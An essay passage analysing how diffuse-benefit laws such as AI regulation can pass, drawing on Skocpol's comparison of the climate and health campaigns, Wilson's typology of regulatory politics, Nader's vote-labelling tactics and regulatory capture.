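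Events since Leicht wrote partly support both sides. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in the 2026 elections, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Experts can no longer keep AI out of mass politics. But voters heard at least as much about electricity, jobs and billionaires as about superintelligence, which is close to the capture that Leicht predicted. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) portrays the results as a Democratic victory over technology donors. If that view lasts, regulation could lose the Republican votes it needs to reach 60 in the Senate.

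Skocpol studied what can happen to experts who have no organised following. After Barack Obama was elected in 2008, USCAP campaigned for a law to cap American carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It expected its corporate members to win over Republicans. A bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Protests by the conservative Tea Party movement spread that summer, and in July 2010 the Senate's leader gave up without bringing a bill to a vote.

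Supporters of the bill had plenty of money. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection received about $80 million to $100 million a year, and another group spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. The bill's supporters asked the public to endorse a general goal while insiders settled the details. In Skocpol's view, this left them without local groups that could press individual senators. The Tea Party had about 900 local groups by her count.

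HCAN took the other approach with $47 million over two years. It connected existing groups in dozens of states and directed their members to contact their own representatives. When a Democratic defeat in a special Senate election endangered the health reform bill, these groups kept pressing hesitant legislators to pass it. The bill became law in March 2010. Skocpol concludes that where each campaign's money went mattered more than how much it had.

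Two campaigns can't settle the question, and they differed in other ways. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, while Democrats from states with coal and oil had reasons to oppose a carbon cap. Democrats also completed the health bill through a procedure that needed only a simple Senate majority, whereas the climate bill needed 60 votes. The Senate insiders whom Skocpol interviewed dismissed HCAN's contribution, though they may have wanted the credit themselves.

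Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* accepts much of Skocpol's account but sees the radicalisation of the conservative movement as the main problem. It points out that hardly anyone else foresaw the Tea Party either. If Republicans would have rejected any bill, a better network might have changed nothing. Skocpol agrees that insider bargains remain necessary but argues that they can't succeed alone.

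In terms of P = em, Skocpol describes a campaign with a high e and a very low m, while Leicht worries that some ways of raising m would lower e. They can both be right. Leicht doesn't estimate how much credibility experts would lose, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the gain in m would outweigh the loss in e. HCAN also resembles Leicht's proposal more than the dispute suggests, because it linked organisations that already had their own members and interests, although it gave them a common programme and his proposal does not.

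### How laws with diffuse benefits pass

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an account of how laws can pass even if most beneficiaries never organise. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) summarises Wilson's division of regulatory politics into four kinds, according to who benefits and who bears the burden.

| | Many people share the benefits | A small group gets the benefits |
|---|---|---|
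| Many people share the costs | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| A small group bears the costs | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

A law against factory pollution is an example of what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. Olson's theory implies that the few factory owners should organise better than the many people who breathe the air. Wilson argues that a political entrepreneur, such as a legislator or a campaigner, can overcome this by making millions of voters care for long enough to frighten Congress.

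Melnick's example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate. Nader labelled legislators' votes as for or against consumers rather than trying to organise consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Newspapers spread the labels, and rival candidates used them at the next election. After he had roused the public several times, the threat of doing so again was usually enough. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a list of the "Dirty Dozen" legislators with the worst records.

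This suggests another way around the free-rider problem, because people who would never give money or attend a march can still vote against a legislator with almost no extra effort if they are voting anyway. The campaign needs a few people to follow committees and publicise how legislators vote, and it needs the public to believe them. Expert credibility is therefore useful even when the campaign is addressing voters, since legislators would not fear a negative label from a discredited group.

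Legislators must also believe the voters might act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters' anger about AI more than the industry's spending, according to the report that NDTV Profit republished. The 2026 results are only weak evidence of this, because Democrats did well nationally and many voters had other reasons to support them.

Companies sometimes also help campaigners pass such laws. The economist Bruce Yandle called these alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that gained when American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors. In 1977, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal together won a rule requiring power stations to clean their smoke, although cheaper and cleaner alternatives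 existed. Melnick stresses that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners and can't sustain a law for long once the Baptists lose influence.

Wilson's scheme is harder to apply when people disagree about a law's effects. DeLong notes the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. If a pause on AI mainly reduced the profits of a few companies, it would be an example of entrepreneurial politics. If it also delayed new medicines, everybody would bear some of the cost, and it would be closer to majoritarian politics. Opponents therefore have good reason to argue that a pause would harm ordinary people, and voters would again depend on experts to tell them whether this was true.

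Public attention also fades after a law passes. In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies start out zealous but eventually surrender to the industries they regulate, because unorganised citizens can't keep up the pressure. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s tried to prevent this by writing strict deadlines into environmental laws and allowing citizens to sue. Some groups used the legal fees from one successful case to pay for the next. Melnick thinks these reforms largely succeeded and that they helped environmental groups survive.

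Even supporters of a popular cause may wait years for their opportunity. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s but did not pass them until 1990. Somebody had to keep the proposals ready while most voters were paying attention to other things.
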